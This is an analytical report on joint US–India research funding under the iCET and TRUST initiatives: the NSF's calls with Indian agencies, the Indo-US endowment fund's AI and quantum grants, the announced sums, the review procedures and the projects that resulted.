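# Joint US–India research funding under iCET: the National Science Foundation, Indian science agencies and the Indo-US Science and Technology Forum

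## What is the joint research funding under iCET, and who pays for it?

The US–India Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET) was a programme of cooperation between the two governments in fields such as semiconductors, space, telecommunications, artificial intelligence (AI) and quantum technology. President Joe Biden and Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced it in May 2022. It began work on 31 January 2023 in Washington, where the two national security advisers, Jake Sullivan and Ajit Doval, led the first meeting (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2023). They also chaired a second meeting in New Delhi in June 2024. Jet engines, drones and chip plants got most of the attention, but iCET also included several small public funds for joint research. Each project they support has an American team and an Indian team, and both governments contribute to the cost.

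iCET did not outlast the change of government in Washington. On 13 February 2025 Modi and President Donald Trump launched TRUST ("Transforming the Relationship Utilizing Strategic Technology"), which covers much the same fields, and iCET was entirely missing from their joint statement, as The Wire's *What Key Issues Are Dropped From India-US Joint Statement* pointed out. Chaudhuri (2025), in *What is the India–United States TRUST Initiative?*, an essay for the think tank Carnegie India, noted that nothing public yet suggested the national security advisers would lead TRUST as they had led iCET. TRUST was still alive in 2026. A senior State Department official cited it in June, according to IANS's *India a key tech partner, says US official after Pax Silica launch* (2026). By October, however, a team from the US National Security Council was preparing to travel to India to "revive" technology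 ties, in the words of Hindustan Times' *Ahead of Marco Rubio’s India visit* (2026), which suggests that they had slackened.

### The agencies and the endowment fund

The US and Indian governments each pay for their own country's researchers, so a joint project is funded by two grants. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency, funds the teams at American institutions. The Indian government funds the Indian teams, mainly through the Department of Science and Technology (DST) and the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which each support a separate set of projects with NSF. The Department of Biotechnology became a third partner of NSF with a joint call in 2024.

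The Indo-US Science and Technology Forum (IUSSTF) is a non-profit body in New Delhi that the two governments created in 2000. Both governments fund it, with DST matching the American money. Its programs include the US–India Science and Technology Endowment Fund, set up in 2009 to support joint projects meant to produce a marketable product. The AI and quantum grants of the iCET years came from this fund.

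The fund has an endowment of American capital, which is left untouched while the interest is spent. The Indian government matches that interest each year, and the two amounts together make up the fund's income. This income depends on interest rates as well as politics, because when the capital earns less, India also has less to match. A summit announcement does not enlarge the fund unless somebody puts in more money. A board of American and Indian members oversees the fund, and the IUSSTF handles daily administration.

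American official documents can be unclear about this arrangement. The White House fact sheet on the June 2024 iCET meeting called the endowment fund "State Department-supported", which is true but leaves out the Indian half. Three months later, in a fact sheet on a Biden–Modi meeting, the White House put "IUSSTF" after the fund's name, as if the fund and the forum that runs it were the same.

### Did iCET have a research budget?

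In these schemes, the agencies and the endowment fund spent their own money, and the two governments announced the results at iCET meetings and leaders' summits. This can be checked against the fact sheets issued at those events.

The January 2023 fact sheet gives no dollar figure. Under research, it lists the signing of an agreement between NSF and Indian science agencies. It leaves the follow-up to the two National Security Councils, which were to "coordinate with their respective ministries, departments and agencies", a role that does not include awarding grants. Its list of attendees includes NSF's director and senior officials from MeitY, but not DST, which was to pay for the Indian half of the first joint projects.

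The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2023) on Modi's state visit that June lists the funders of each research grant and some of the amounts. The endowment fund was to offer $2 million for AI and quantum technology. NSF and DST were both to fund joint projects in computing and related fields, with no amount given. At the iCET meeting of June 2024, funding was again tied to specific agencies, with nearly $5 million for joint research arranged between NSF and DST, and a separate $5 million for a telecommunications trial coming from the US Agency for International Development.

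The White House wrote in June 2023 that NSF and MeitY would bring "fresh funding" to joint projects, and NSF used the same phrase in August. "Fresh" seems to mean that these two bodies had not run a call together before, although read literally it could mean that iCET had drawn new money from the two treasuries. Neither text identifies a new appropriation, and NSF issued the resulting call as a Dear Colleague Letter, a type of notice that often invites proposals within existing programmes.

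In June 2024, the national security advisers resolved to "unlock" more than $90 million over five years for a new university institute. The fact sheet attributes the money to "U.S. and Indian government funding" and names no agency. This is the closest iCET came to having its own research budget, and the funding seems never to have gone beyond a plan.

iCET was still relevant to the funding. It brought the head of NSF into talks with the security advisers and gave the agencies deadlines for announcements. It is hard to tell how much this raised spending above what the agencies would have spent anyway, because cooperation was already well established. In the five years before the first meeting, NSF had put over $146 million into collaborative work with researchers and educators across India.

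### The implementation arrangements of 2023

In 2023 the agencies did reach a set of agreements, known as implementation arrangements, on how to fund projects together. NSF officials signed the first at the White House in January, during the iCET talks, in a ceremony with India's ambassador, Taranjit Singh Sandhu. NSF said it was meant to streamline how the two countries select and fund joint projects. It covered computer science, engineering, geosciences, mathematics, the physical sciences and "emerging technologies". In June the White House described a new arrangement between NSF and DST, presumably the same one, with the fields narrowed to computer and information science, cybersecurity and cyber-physical systems (machines and infrastructure controlled by software).

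MeitY has its own budget and its own agreement with NSF. NSF's director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, and the ministry's secretary, Alkesh Kumar Sharma, signed the agreement at NSF's headquarters in May 2023, according to NSF. Business Standard's *Joint call for proposal under MeitY-NSF research collaboration announced* also dates it to that month. On 21 August they announced the first joint call in New Delhi. NSF's *Special Guidelines for Submitting Collaborative Proposals*, the text of that call, is based on the May agreement and covers semiconductors, next-generation communications, cybersecurity, green technologies and intelligent transportation. The next day Panchanathan signed another arrangement with India's Department of Biotechnology, which led to a separate call in February 2024.

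The announcements of these arrangements set the terms on which two agencies could fund research together, but left all funding amounts to the calls for proposals that followed.

The same division of labour continued under TRUST. The joint statement of February 2025, published on the Indian prime minister's website (PMINDIA 2025), announced a partnership between NSF and the Anusandhan National Research Foundation, another Indian public funder of research. It gave no amount for that partnership or for research under TRUST as a whole.

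### The funding streams and their announced sums

The table shows what the two governments made public. Agencies still have to award an announced sum to particular laboratories, and they often pay out a grant over several years. The first row predates the first iCET meeting but is included because the White House listed 35 collaborations between NSF and DST among the results of the June 2023 summit, and these are almost certainly the 35 awards that NSF had announced in August 2022. The Potomac Officers Club, a networking organisation for US government contractors, put the awards' combined value at $2.8 million and counted it as part of NSF's own spending.

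| Stream | Funders | Year | Number of awards | Announced sum | Whose money the sum covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links between US researchers and India's Technology Innovation Hubs | NSF, with DST as Indian partner | 2022 | 35 | $2.8 million | NSF's |
| NSF–DST joint projects | NSF and DST | 2024 | 11 | "$5+ million" | "Combined"; shares not stated |
| NSF–MeitY joint projects | NSF and MeitY | Call 2023, awards 2024 | 12 | Nearly $10 million | "Combined"; shares not stated |
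| NSF–Department of Biotechnology joint projects | NSF and the Department of Biotechnology | Call 2024 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Endowment fund grants for AI and quantum technology | Interest on the US endowment, matched by India | Call 2023, awards 2024 | 17 | $2 million for the call; not stated for the awards | Not stated |

In the White House fact sheet of September 2024, "combined" could mean the total of American and Indian money, or only the total of the separate awards. A reader therefore cannot work out from the fact sheet how much either government promised.

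The announcements also make it easy to count the same money twice. In June 2024 the White House reported a "first tranche" of NSF–DST awards worth nearly $5 million, and in September it reported 11 NSF–DST awards worth a little over $5 million. Both gave next-generation telecommunications, connected vehicles and machine learning as examples of subjects. These look like one batch announced twice rather than $10 million in all. Similarly, the June 2023 fact sheet mentions the endowment fund's $2 million grant twice in one paragraph, in nearly identical words.

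The announced sums for the 2024 NSF–DST projects, the NSF–MeitY projects and the endowment fund's call total about $17 million, an unknown part of which may be Indian money. NSF's earlier spending on work with Indian partners averaged about $29 million a year, so the total equals roughly seven months of that spending. The comparison is rough because NSF's figure covers many kinds of collaboration, but it shows that the research money announced around iCET was modest compared with what NSF was already spending.

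In New Delhi in August 2023, Panchanathan said NSF had invested nearly $150 million "in India" through more than 200 projects. "With India" would have been more accurate, because NSF funds research at American institutions.

### Two schemes outside these streams

The $90 million figure comes from the US–India Global Challenges Institute, and is by far the largest sum anybody attached to research under iCET. The idea came from universities. The Association of American Universities (AAU), which represents leading research universities, and the council of the Indian Institutes of Technology agreed to establish the institute and, in the AAU's words, to "seek support for" it. It was to be a virtual network. Reports of the agreement in September 2023, including the Free Press Journal's *G20 Summit 2023* (2023), gave the initial joint investment as at least $10 million. The AAU listed five fields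 of work, from semiconductors to pandemic preparedness, and expected a governing council in 2024.

The institute most likely never began work as a funder, so the $90 million should not be added to the sums in the table. The White House welcomed the "launch" of the network in June 2023, but IIT Kanpur still described the institute as "proposed" in February 2024, when DST called American and Indian universities together to move the plan forward. At the iCET meeting in June 2024, the two sides resolved to unlock more than $90 million, and there was a signed statement of intent. That September, Biden and Modi planned to "mobilize up to $90+ million" over five years, which makes the figure both a ceiling and a floor, and their officials were still "identifying options" for carrying out the June statement. The Trump–Modi joint statement of February 2025 covers NSF's Indian partnerships and ties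 between universities but doesn't mention the institute. There has been no public sign since then of a governing council, call for proposals or grant.

The TRUST Fellowship, by contrast, has private backers and had a planned start date. The US ambassador, Sergio Gor, launched it in Bengaluru in September 2026. According to IANS's *US Ambassador Sergio Gor launches TRUST Fellowship for collaboration on critical technologies* (2026), the support comes from Kris Gopalakrishnan of Pratithi Investments, who co-founded the software company Infosys, and from the philanthropy of Kiran Mazumdar-Shaw, who founded the drug maker Biocon. The partner institutions are the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, the Indian Institute of Science and the Manipal Academy of Higher Education.

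The fellowship pays American postdoctoral researchers and early-career faculty a stipend for 12 months of joint research with Indian institutions, in fields including AI, semiconductors, quantum computing and biotechnology. Private Indian money supports these American researchers, whereas under the NSF calls each government pays for its own researchers. The official statement described the scheme as a public–private initiative, but IANS did not report any government contribution, the total budget or the number of fellows.

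## How does a joint call by NSF and an Indian agency work?

NSF set the terms of its two main Indian calls in a pair of 2023 Dear Colleague Letters. NSF 23-114 covers the call with DST, and NSF 23-139, which followed on 18 August, covers the call with MeitY. The procedure is nearly the same in both. American and Indian researchers write one proposal, and NSF reviews it for both countries as the "coordinating agency". NSF used the same model for a single round with India's Department of Biotechnology in 2024.

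### The fields, and where AI fits

The DST call covered NSF's core computer science programmes, cyber-physical systems and cybersecurity. AI was not listed as a separate area. The closest topic in DST's guidelines for Indian applicants was Robust Intelligence, an NSF programme for research on intelligent systems that must cope with complex, realistic settings. An AI project could also qualify under data research, or under cyber-physical systems, where DST counted learning and autonomy among the relevant subjects. DST would not consider proposals outside the listed areas.

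MeitY's five fields, which range from semiconductors to intelligent transportation, are more applied than DST's. AI is not one of them, but NSF's Division of Information and Intelligent Systems took part, so researchers could propose AI work that served one of the five, such as intelligent transportation. NSF's engineering and materials divisions also took part. NSF invited prototypes, pilot-scale demonstrations and field deployment, and strongly encouraged teams to find industry partners and testbeds, whereas the DST letter is mostly about new knowledge.

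MeitY also tried to attract applicants. The India Semiconductor Mission's web page *MEITY - NSF Research Collaboration* lists two webinars and a two-day workshop in New Delhi in November 2023, with a discussion group for each field. The target date for proposals was 5 January 2024.

### From one proposal to two awards

Under the DST call, the American and Indian researchers wrote a joint proposal explaining who would do what and how the two groups would cooperate. The American partner submitted it to one of NSF's ordinary programmes, with "NSF-DST:" in the title, and the Indian partner sent a copy to DST within a week. DST required the summary, description and references to be identical in both versions, and it rejected any application that only one side had submitted.

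The budgets stayed separate, but NSF received the Indian budget as an attachment, in dollars, so that it could see the cost of the whole project. If the two teams requested money for the same thing, NSF could return the proposal without review. NSF's forms listed the Indian researchers as "non-NSF funded collaborators", a label that NSF described as administrative. They had to supply a short biography but not a list of their other grants.

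DST then checked that the Indian researchers were eligible and had a real part in the work. They needed regular posts at a university, a national laboratory or a non-profit research institution, and the principal investigator could not be due to retire during the project. Each researcher could lead only one proposal per call. DST also excluded anyone already working on two or more projects from its international division that would run past the end of 2023. A joint proposal counted toward NSF's limit on submissions per researcher, so the Ohio scientist might be unable to submit something else.

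NSF alone ran the scientific review. It chose the experts, who assessed the proposal's intellectual merit and wider benefits to society under NSF's usual process. DST did not conduct its own review, but its officials could observe the discussions and read the reviews with the reviewers' names removed. The MeitY letter has stricter wording, requiring officials to keep the reviews confidential and report any breach to NSF immediately.

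The MeitY letter also gave NSF more freedom in organising the review. Under the DST call, joint proposals went into the same funding round as other proposals. For MeitY proposals, NSF could do the same, have each one reviewed individually, or convene a separate panel.

If NSF recommended a project after review, NSF and the Indian agency each made an award to the team in its own country. Under the MeitY call, the partner institutions also had to give both agencies a signed agreement before receiving the money, setting out who would own and could use any intellectual property from the project. DST applicants faced no such condition. NSF did not ask for the agreement with the application, which spared unsuccessful teams the legal work. The requirement makes sense for a call that encouraged prototypes and industry partners.

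After the award, each team reported to its own funder. The two agencies had to decide jointly on any change to the project's scope.

### "No separate NSF funds"

Both letters state that there are "no separate NSF funds available for this effort", so the Ohio scientist's proposal had to compete with all the others in the same programme, most of which had no Indian partner. It could fail even if DST wanted to pay for the Chennai half. The "fresh funding" promised for the MeitY call therefore included no separate money from NSF. The Indian agencies were free to set money aside, though neither letter mentions a reserved sum.

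This arrangement holds joint projects to the same standard as any other NSF project, which protects them from the suspicion that they were funded for diplomatic reasons. It also avoids double review. If two agencies each funded one proposal in five and judged them independently, only one joint proposal in 25 would pass both reviews. A single review removes this penalty, though the penalty would be smaller in practice because reviewers agree with each other more often than chance would predict.

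The drawback is that nobody can promise in advance how much research will be funded. If no joint proposal had ranked high enough, NSF could have made no awards, whatever the two governments had said at a summit. Success at NSF doesn't guarantee a complete project either, because the Indian agency still has to find the researchers eligible and agree to fund them. In the letters, each agency states only that it "intends" to make awards.

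India also gives up a good deal of influence. DST helped choose the fields and could turn away ineligible applicants, but it had no vote on the merit of the remaining proposals. A project that mattered greatly to India but only moderately to American reviewers would have had little chance.

A single review with no money set aside seems a reasonable trade-off for a small programme of joint research. It suits iCET's political aims less well, because governments that want to show a growing partnership need a predictable number of projects.

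### What one project could receive

Under DST's guidelines, NSF can give the American team up to $600,000 and DST can give the Indian team up to INR 20 million, over a period of up to three years. At 83 rupees to the dollar, the Indian grant is worth about $241,000, so a project with both maximum grants would receive about $840,000 over three years, or $280,000 a year. NSF would pay 71% of the total. DST warned applicants that the two sides might not get equal grants. Research staff cost less in India, so the difference in what the two teams can do is smaller than the difference in dollars.

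DST also limited what the Indian team could buy. The grant was primarily for exchange visits, consumables, contingencies and minor equipment, and the equipment could not exceed 20% of the project cost. If "project cost" means the Indian budget, that is at most INR 4 million, or about $48,000. Flights had to be in economy class. Applicants had to certify that their institution already had the basic equipment and that they would not ask DST to buy it. The guidelines do not list salaries among the grant's main purposes, but DST's budget form has lines for staff and overheads, so the grant could pay for some salaries.

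These rules favour teams that already have a good laboratory. They are a particular problem for AI research that needs a lot of computing power, because in 2023 a single server with eight of the best graphics processors typically cost more than the entire Indian grant. An Indian team would have had to use machines its institution already owned, or the American partner's.

### The later calls on materials and networks

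In early 2025 DST joined a much larger competition, NSF's Designing Materials to Revolutionize and Engineer our Future (DMREF). This programme funds teams that develop new materials by using theory, computer simulation and experiments in a repeating loop, often with the help of machine learning. NSF expected to spend $40 million on 20 to 25 awards. India, Israel, Canada and Germany were the four new foreign partners, and each proposal could involve only one of them.

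NSF's policy was again to give "no funding preference" to proposals with a foreign partner. The American grants were far larger than under the computing call, but the limit on Indian grants stayed at INR 20 million. That sum now had to cover up to four years, according to *DMREF*, a notice from India's Council of Scientific and Industrial Research (CSIR).

| | Computing call with DST (2023) | Materials call with DST (2025) |
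|---|---|---|
| NSF's part | Up to $600,000 | $1.5–2 million expected |
| DST's part | Up to INR 20 million (about $241,000) | Up to INR 20 million (about $241,000) |
| Duration | Up to three years | Four years |
| India's share of the total, with DST's part at its ceiling | 29% or more | 11–14% |

India's funding ceiling was also the lowest among the four partner countries. A team with two or more Israeli investigators, for example, could get up to $568,000 for the Israeli part. An Indian group in a materials project was therefore likely to be a junior partner, at least financially. Applications closed on 4 February 2025, nine days before Trump and Modi launched TRUST. FindGrants lists at least one joint project, on heat-resistant alloys, among the resulting awards.

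MeitY's cooperation with NSF also continued after the change of government. In May 2025 NSF opened *Verticals-enabling Intelligent Network Systems (VINES)* (2025), a call for research on advanced wireless networks, with deadlines that August and September. NSF, industry and other partners planned to invest up to $100 million in the whole programme. In July, NSF (2025) held a webinar with MeitY for American and Indian teams that wanted to apply together. This route led to new grants. IANS's *US, India join hands on soybean AI research* (2026) reported an NSF award of $528,137 under the NSF–MeitY label, for a project starting in October 2026.

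### Is any call open in late 2026?

Probably no joint call is open now. Each of the 2023 letters was to remain in effect until NSF archived it, and NSF has now archived both. The deadlines for the materials and network calls passed in 2025. In early December 2026, NSF's list of opportunities by country had no entry for India, although it had entries for nine other countries, including Israel, Germany and Brazil.

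That list is not fully reliable. It shows the materials programme only under Germany, but in August 2026 the programme's own NSF page still named DST as a partner. NSF expects to run the materials competition in odd-numbered years if it has the money, so the next chance for a joint proposal with DST could come in 2027. NSF has not published a new call.

Two other funding opportunities are of limited use. NSF invites researchers who already have a quantum grant to request extra money for international work. India is not among the twelve countries NSF names as being of particular interest, though it will consider requests involving other countries. No Indian agency has agreed to match that money. DST's *Building U.S.-India Partnerships to Drive Innovation in Critical Minerals and Quantum Technology* announced the endowment fund's own 2026 competition, but NSF had no role in it and it closed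 on 31 July, according to fundsforNGOs' *U.S.-India Technology Innovation Partnership Grant* (2026).

NSF could not reissue the DST letter unchanged, because it has since reorganised the programmes behind it. Under the letter, American applicants had to use the "Small" project class. In July 2025, NSF's *Future Computing Research (Future CoRe)* (2025) replaced the core computing and cyber-physical programmes and merged their small and medium classes into one, with a maximum of $1 million over four years. NSF plans to spend up to $280 million a year on as many as 600 of these projects. A new call with DST might therefore allow bigger American grants, which would widen the gap between American and Indian funding unless DST raised its own ceiling.

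### The new research security rules

Applicants to future calls will also be subject to the rules in NSF's *Important Notice No. 149* (2025). The rules took effect on 2 December 2025, a delay of nearly two months that NSF attributed to its lack of a budget during that autumn's government shutdown. Senior researchers on a proposal must certify that they have taken research security training within the previous 12 months. They must also certify, as NSF already required, that they do not belong to a "malign foreign talent recruitment program", meaning a foreign recruitment scheme that US law treats as a security threat. Universities must keep the contracts for their researchers' foreign posts and grants and show them to NSF on request. NSF may use analytical tools to look for undisclosed ties.

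For work with India this mostly means more paperwork for the American team. A professor in Ohio with a visiting post in Chennai would need to have the contract on file. The rules also oblige American universities to report foreign funding of $50,000 or more, but only from "countries of concern". NSF names China, North Korea, Russia and Iran, and Indian money does not count unless the Secretary of State adds India to the list. The Indian researchers themselves would probably escape the training and certification, since in the materials call NSF did not class foreign partners as senior personnel. (NSF is also planning to pilot a "TRUST" framework for security concerns, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*, which is unrelated to the US–India initiative of that name.)

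According to USC's *NSF Announces Upcoming Policy Restricting Collaborations with Certain Foreign Entities* (2026), NSF gave notice in July 2026 that it would ban collaboration on its projects with organisations on US restricted lists. NSF planned to introduce the ban during the fiscal year beginning in October 2026. Senior researchers on NSF projects will also be barred from holding posts at these organisations or accepting research support from them, according to the University of Rochester. NCURA's *NSF to Bar Research Collaborations with Restricted Foreign Entities*, a post on a forum for research administrators, quotes the American Institute of Physics as saying that the lists include many Chinese companies and some Chinese universities. The ban would stop a project with India only if the Indian institution or another organisation involved was on one of the lists.

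## What did the NSF calls fund, and what came of it?

In 2022 NSF and its Indian partners funded 35 small additions to existing research. In 2024 the two governments announced 23 larger awards under the DST and MeitY calls. NSF has since made at least one more award with MeitY, for a soybean project that began in October 2026. The known projects from 2024 run until 2027, and the early results are a few papers, some control designs and the training of several students.

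### The supplements of 2022

In February 2022, eleven months before iCET's first meeting, NSF invited researchers who already held certain computing and engineering grants to request extra money for work with an Indian partner. NSF's *Supplemental Funding Requests to Conduct US-India Collaborative Research* set the limit at $100,000 or 20% of the original grant, whichever was lower, so only grants of $500,000 or more could qualify for the full $100,000. A supplement could run for up to a year, but not past the end of the original grant. It could pay for the American team's time and travel, but not for the Indian collaborators.

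The Indian money came through six Technology Innovation Hubs, which DST supports at five Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs) and the Indian Statistical Institute in Kolkata. Their specialities include computer vision, data science and cobotics (robots that work alongside people). The American researcher applied to NSF, and the Indian partner applied to a hub with the same summary of the work. NSF and the hubs made their selections separately, so both had to select a joint project for it to go ahead. The 2023 calls ended this double selection by leaving the scientific review to NSF.

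The $2.8 million reported in NSF's *Facilitating US-India bilateral research collaborations* averages $80,000 for each of the 35 supplements. India Education Diary's *IIT Delhi’s Technology Innovation Hub IHFC Gets 12 Projects* gave a larger figure for the joint programme, Rs 46 crore (about $6 million). If that total includes NSF's money, the Indian side contributed a little over $3 million, slightly more than half. India's share was probably smaller in the later DST round, where the funding ceiling was much lower for the Indian team than for the American one.

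The IIT Delhi hub received 12 of the 35 projects. According to India Education Diary, some of their Indian leaders were based outside Delhi, at Tezpur University in the north-east, a government engineering institute in Durgapur and several other IITs.

One project connected Columbia University with IIT Roorkee and the Indian Statistical Institute. *Networked Adaptive Traffic Signal Control in IoT-Enabled Smart Cities*, by Saxena, Aggarwal and colleagues, describes its aim as a network of traffic lights that adapt to the traffic around them. Columbia already had an NSF project on the subject and a testbed in New York, and the Indian side had a testbed in Ludhiana, Punjab. The researchers planned to combine computer vision and machine learning with a digital twin, a computer model that follows the state of a real place.

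The results of these supplements are hard to trace. A supplement becomes part of the original NSF grant and shares its number, so a paper that credits the grant may have nothing to do with India. The sums were also small. At an American laboratory, $80,000 might pay for one doctoral student for a year and some flights, enough to start a collaboration but rarely to finish a study.

### How much were the iCET awards worth?

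The White House's total for the DST awards rose slightly after the iCET meeting of June 2024, from nearly $5 million to "$5+ million" in September. One of the projects had started in March and another in May, before either announcement. A third started in July, so the September figure may include awards that NSF completed over the summer.

The average award was much larger in the MeitY round, which the White House announced that September.

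| | NSF–DST | NSF–MeitY |
|---|---|---|
| Awards announced | 11 | 12 |
| Announced total | "$5+ million" | Nearly $10 million |
| Average per award | About $455,000 or slightly more | About $830,000 or slightly less |
| Average if the total covers both countries, as a share of the DST call's $840,000 ceiling | About 54% | Not applicable |

Both totals probably include Indian money. In an account of the June meeting, NSF described the nearly $5 million as a commitment between itself and DST. However, the size of the awards would also be plausible if NSF had provided the whole sum, since the average would be about 76% of the $600,000 it allowed for the American half of a project.

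The case that the total includes Indian money is stronger for the MeitY call, because an average of $830,000 per award would be high for the American share alone. CPS-VO, a website for researchers in NSF's cyber-physical systems programme, lists one of the MeitY awards as a "Small" project, the same class that NSF required for the DST call. If NSF paid no more than $600,000 per award here too, MeitY must have contributed at least a quarter of the total. This is an estimate, since the MeitY call had its own terms and also drew on NSF's engineering and materials programmes.

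The number of awards may also overstate the number of projects, because NSF often gives each American university in a collaboration its own award. If it did so here, the 12 MeitY awards could represent fewer than 12 projects, and the average funding per project would be higher than the average per award.

MeitY had invited proposals in five fields, but the White House named four when it described the awards: semiconductors, communications, green technologies and intelligent transportation. It did not mention the fifth, cybersecurity, either because no proposal in that field succeeded or because the White House left it out of the summary. No awards had yet been announced under the separate call with India's Department of Biotechnology, and the White House expected results by the end of 2024.

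### Cars, drones and sign language

The White House did not name any of the 23 projects. Some can still be found because NSF put "NSF-DST" or "NSF-MeitY" in their titles.

Xiaopeng Li of the University of Wisconsin–Madison leads a DST project on automated vehicles at intersections. An automated car may drive smoothly by itself, but a stream of them may disrupt traffic because they all use the same logic. Li hypothesizes that these cars respond only to current traffic and follow much the same rule everywhere. Human drivers are less consistent, but they draw on experience and adapt to their surroundings, which may keep traffic moving in difficult conditions.

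The project plan in CPS-VO's *Safety-Aware Behavior-Driven Reinforcement Learning Based Autonomous Driving Solution for Urban Areas* has three steps. The researchers first test the hypothesis on data from real roads. They then use mathematical models and simulations to study how individual behaviour affects traffic as a whole. Finally, they build a controller using meta-learning, a form of machine learning in which a system practises on varied tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. The controller is meant to work at both orderly American intersections and less structured Indian ones, which the Wisconsin team could not easily study at home.

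*Turning “Tragedy of the Commons (ToC)” into “Emergent Cooperative Behavior (ECB)”* (Li, 2025), a poster about the same award, listed four papers a year into the grant. One was a dataset on the movements of automated vehicles, published in *Scientific Data*. Two were preprints, one of which tested statistically whether drivers respond only to the current situation, a question central to the hypothesis. The fourth, on the safe control of vehicles that can join together, was still under review. The poster also showed tests with small robots and full-size vehicles, but gave no figures for any improvement in traffic flow. It did not name the Indian partner, so it is difficult to judge how much of this work the two countries did together.

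The Indian role is clearer in a DST project on drones that monitor wildfires and floods. Amit Sanyal of Syracuse University leads it with Srikant Sukumar of IIT Bombay. A drone near a fire has to hold its course in gusty air. In their design, the drone combines readings from motion sensors and a depth camera to estimate its own movement and the force pushing it off course, and its controller counteracts that force. The calculations have to be simple enough to run on a computer that a small drone can carry. Several drones must also coordinate their movements.

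The project plan in CPS-VO's *Autonomous Operations of Multi-UAV Uncrewed Aerial Systems using Onboard Sensing* includes indoor and outdoor tests. In April 2025, Sanyal, Sukumar and colleagues presented the design on a poster of the same title but did not give measurements of its performance. They reported that the project had fully or partly supported two doctoral students and involved a master's student and an undergraduate, who planned to continue as a doctoral student. Sanyal and Sukumar's method for estimating disturbances had also become a topic in a graduate course.

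Another DST–NSF grant supports AI games that teach sign language to deaf children. Thad Starner of the Georgia Institute of Technology works on it with four researchers at the Goa campus of the Indian university BITS Pilani. Many deaf children have hearing parents and may miss early exposure to a language they can fully use. The software will recognise the signs a child makes and respond within the game. The team plans two tools, CopyCat and PopSignAI, for both Indian and American Sign Language, and intends to release its resources as open source. Joshi's *Received the DST-NSF Grant for the 'GameSignAI' Project* does not state the amount or the year of the call, though the subject would fit the 2023 call.

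The reason for an Indian partner is less obvious in the other two projects on CPS-VO. Lang Tong's DST project is about sharing electricity in small local grids, where the cheapest arrangement may be unfair to poorer households or leave the grid vulnerable to failures. Pratik Chaudhari's MeitY project uses flying and ground robots with cameras and 5G radios to build a live digital model of a construction site, which could help managers spot hazards and use equipment more efficiently.

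| Project | American lead | Indian partner | Indian funder | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated vehicles at intersections | Xiaopeng Li, Wisconsin–Madison | Not stated | DST | May 2024–April 2027 |
| Drones for fires and floods | Amit Sanyal, Syracuse | Srikant Sukumar, IIT Bombay | DST | March 2024–February 2027 |
| Fair access to energy in local grids | Lang Tong | Not stated | DST | July 2024–June 2027 |
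| Digital twins of construction sites | Pratik Chaudhari | Not stated | MeitY | September 2024–August 2027 |
| Sign-language games | Thad Starner, Georgia Tech | BITS Pilani, Goa | DST | Not stated |

AI is central to the sign-language games and to Li's controller, but the drone project relies mainly on control theory. The announced totals are therefore a poor measure of American and Indian spending on AI research. These five projects may not be typical, since four of them appear on a website devoted to cyber-physical systems, which would not list projects on semiconductors or computing theory.

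### SoyWatch

The partnership between NSF and MeitY produced new research after iCET ended. In July 2026, Congressman Steve Cohen of Tennessee announced a $528,137 grant to Xiaolei Huang, a computer scientist at the University of Memphis, under VINES, NSF's wireless-network programme (IANS, 2026). The project, SoyWatch, began on 1 October 2026 and will run until 30 September 2029.

SoyWatch is meant to help plant breeders develop better soybeans. The researchers plan to put sensors in fields to measure nutrients, moisture and other conditions. Drones will help collect the data over large areas, using communication systems designed to save energy. The team will also develop language models that can interpret sensor readings and drone images together. Breeders could use the results to compare the traits of different plants, manage pests and forecast yields.

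The Memphis grant averages about $176,000 a year but is probably only part of the American funding. The University of Missouri and Kennesaw State University are also partners, and the grant's title begins with "Collaborative Research", NSF's usual label for projects in which each university gets its own award. The Indian partners are IIT Delhi, an agricultural university in Kashmir and the National Soybean Research Institute. IANS did not report MeitY's contribution. By early December 2026, SoyWatch had been running for two months, too short a time for research results.

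Smart Scout, a soybean project easily confused with SoyWatch, does not count toward the MeitY total because NSF funds it under a separate scheme with Japan, India and Australia. Kansas State University leads Smart Scout, which also has an Indian partner and uses computer vision to estimate yields and detect plants that have fallen over.

### Did NSF's 2025 cuts affect the joint projects?

NSF cancelled more than a thousand grants in the spring of 2025, many of them for research related to diversity or misinformation. It is unclear whether any of the joint awards with India were among them. The Syracuse and Wisconsin teams presented their projects as active that April and May, but their awards could have been cancelled later.

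Tong's energy project looks the most at risk of losing its funding among the known projects, because its title begins with "Equitable Energy Access" and its summary mentions income inequality. CPS-VO lists its end date as June 2027, but that may be the date NSF set at the start, so it does not show that the funding continued. SoyWatch shows that NSF was still willing to fund new work with MeitY in 2026, whatever happened to older grants.

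### A comparison with NSF's earlier spending

The awards look even smaller beside NSF's earlier spending on work with India when the Indian money is excluded. Under the DST call's funding ceilings, NSF's share was 71%. If the same share applied to the roughly $15 million in the DST and MeitY rounds, NSF paid about $10.7 million. NSF spent $146 million on work with India in the five years before iCET, so $10.7 million would equal a little over four months of spending at that rate.

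Comparing the number of awards gives a similar result. NSF's director counted 200 or more projects over five years, or at least 40 a year. At that rate, the 23 awards of 2024 equal about seven months of projects. The earlier projects averaged at most $750,000 each, less than the average MeitY award but well above the average DST award.

The joint calls required an Indian team with its own budget, so a dollar spent under them may have supported closer cooperation than a dollar in the earlier total.

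NSF had no separate money for the two calls, so the clearest candidate for new research spending is the Indian contribution. This was around $4 million if DST paid 29% of its round and MeitY at least a quarter of its own, and it added to research spending only if the two agencies would not have spent it on other research.

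## What did the endowment fund's AI and quantum grants pay for, and what came of them?

In 2024 the endowment fund awarded 17 grants of nearly $120,000 each, 11 for AI and six for quantum technology. Most of the AI grants went to medical tools. The best-documented project is a lung-screening pilot in northern India, which found 11 cases of tuberculosis among about 500 people. Later competitions have covered advanced materials, critical minerals (raw materials, such as lithium and rare earths, whose supply governments consider insecure) and, in 2026, quantum technology again.

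### From a summit to 17 grants

Biden and Modi announced the competition in June 2023, with up to $2 million available. The fund named it "Quantum Technologies and Artificial Intelligence for Transforming Lives". The US ambassador, Eric Garcetti, hosted a ceremony for the winners on 10 October 2024. The grants totalled just over $2 million, according to The Tribune's *11 Artificial Intelligence, 6 quantum projects get $2 million in research grants*.

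The IUSSTF's annual report gives the number of applications.

| | AI | Quantum | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 153 | 44 | 196 |
| Shortlisted | Not stated | Not stated | 49 |
| Funded | 11 | 6 | 17 |
| Success rate | 7.2% | 13.6% | 8.7% |

The two subtotals add up to 197, one more than the total. The IUSSTF may have counted one application under both themes or made a mistake.

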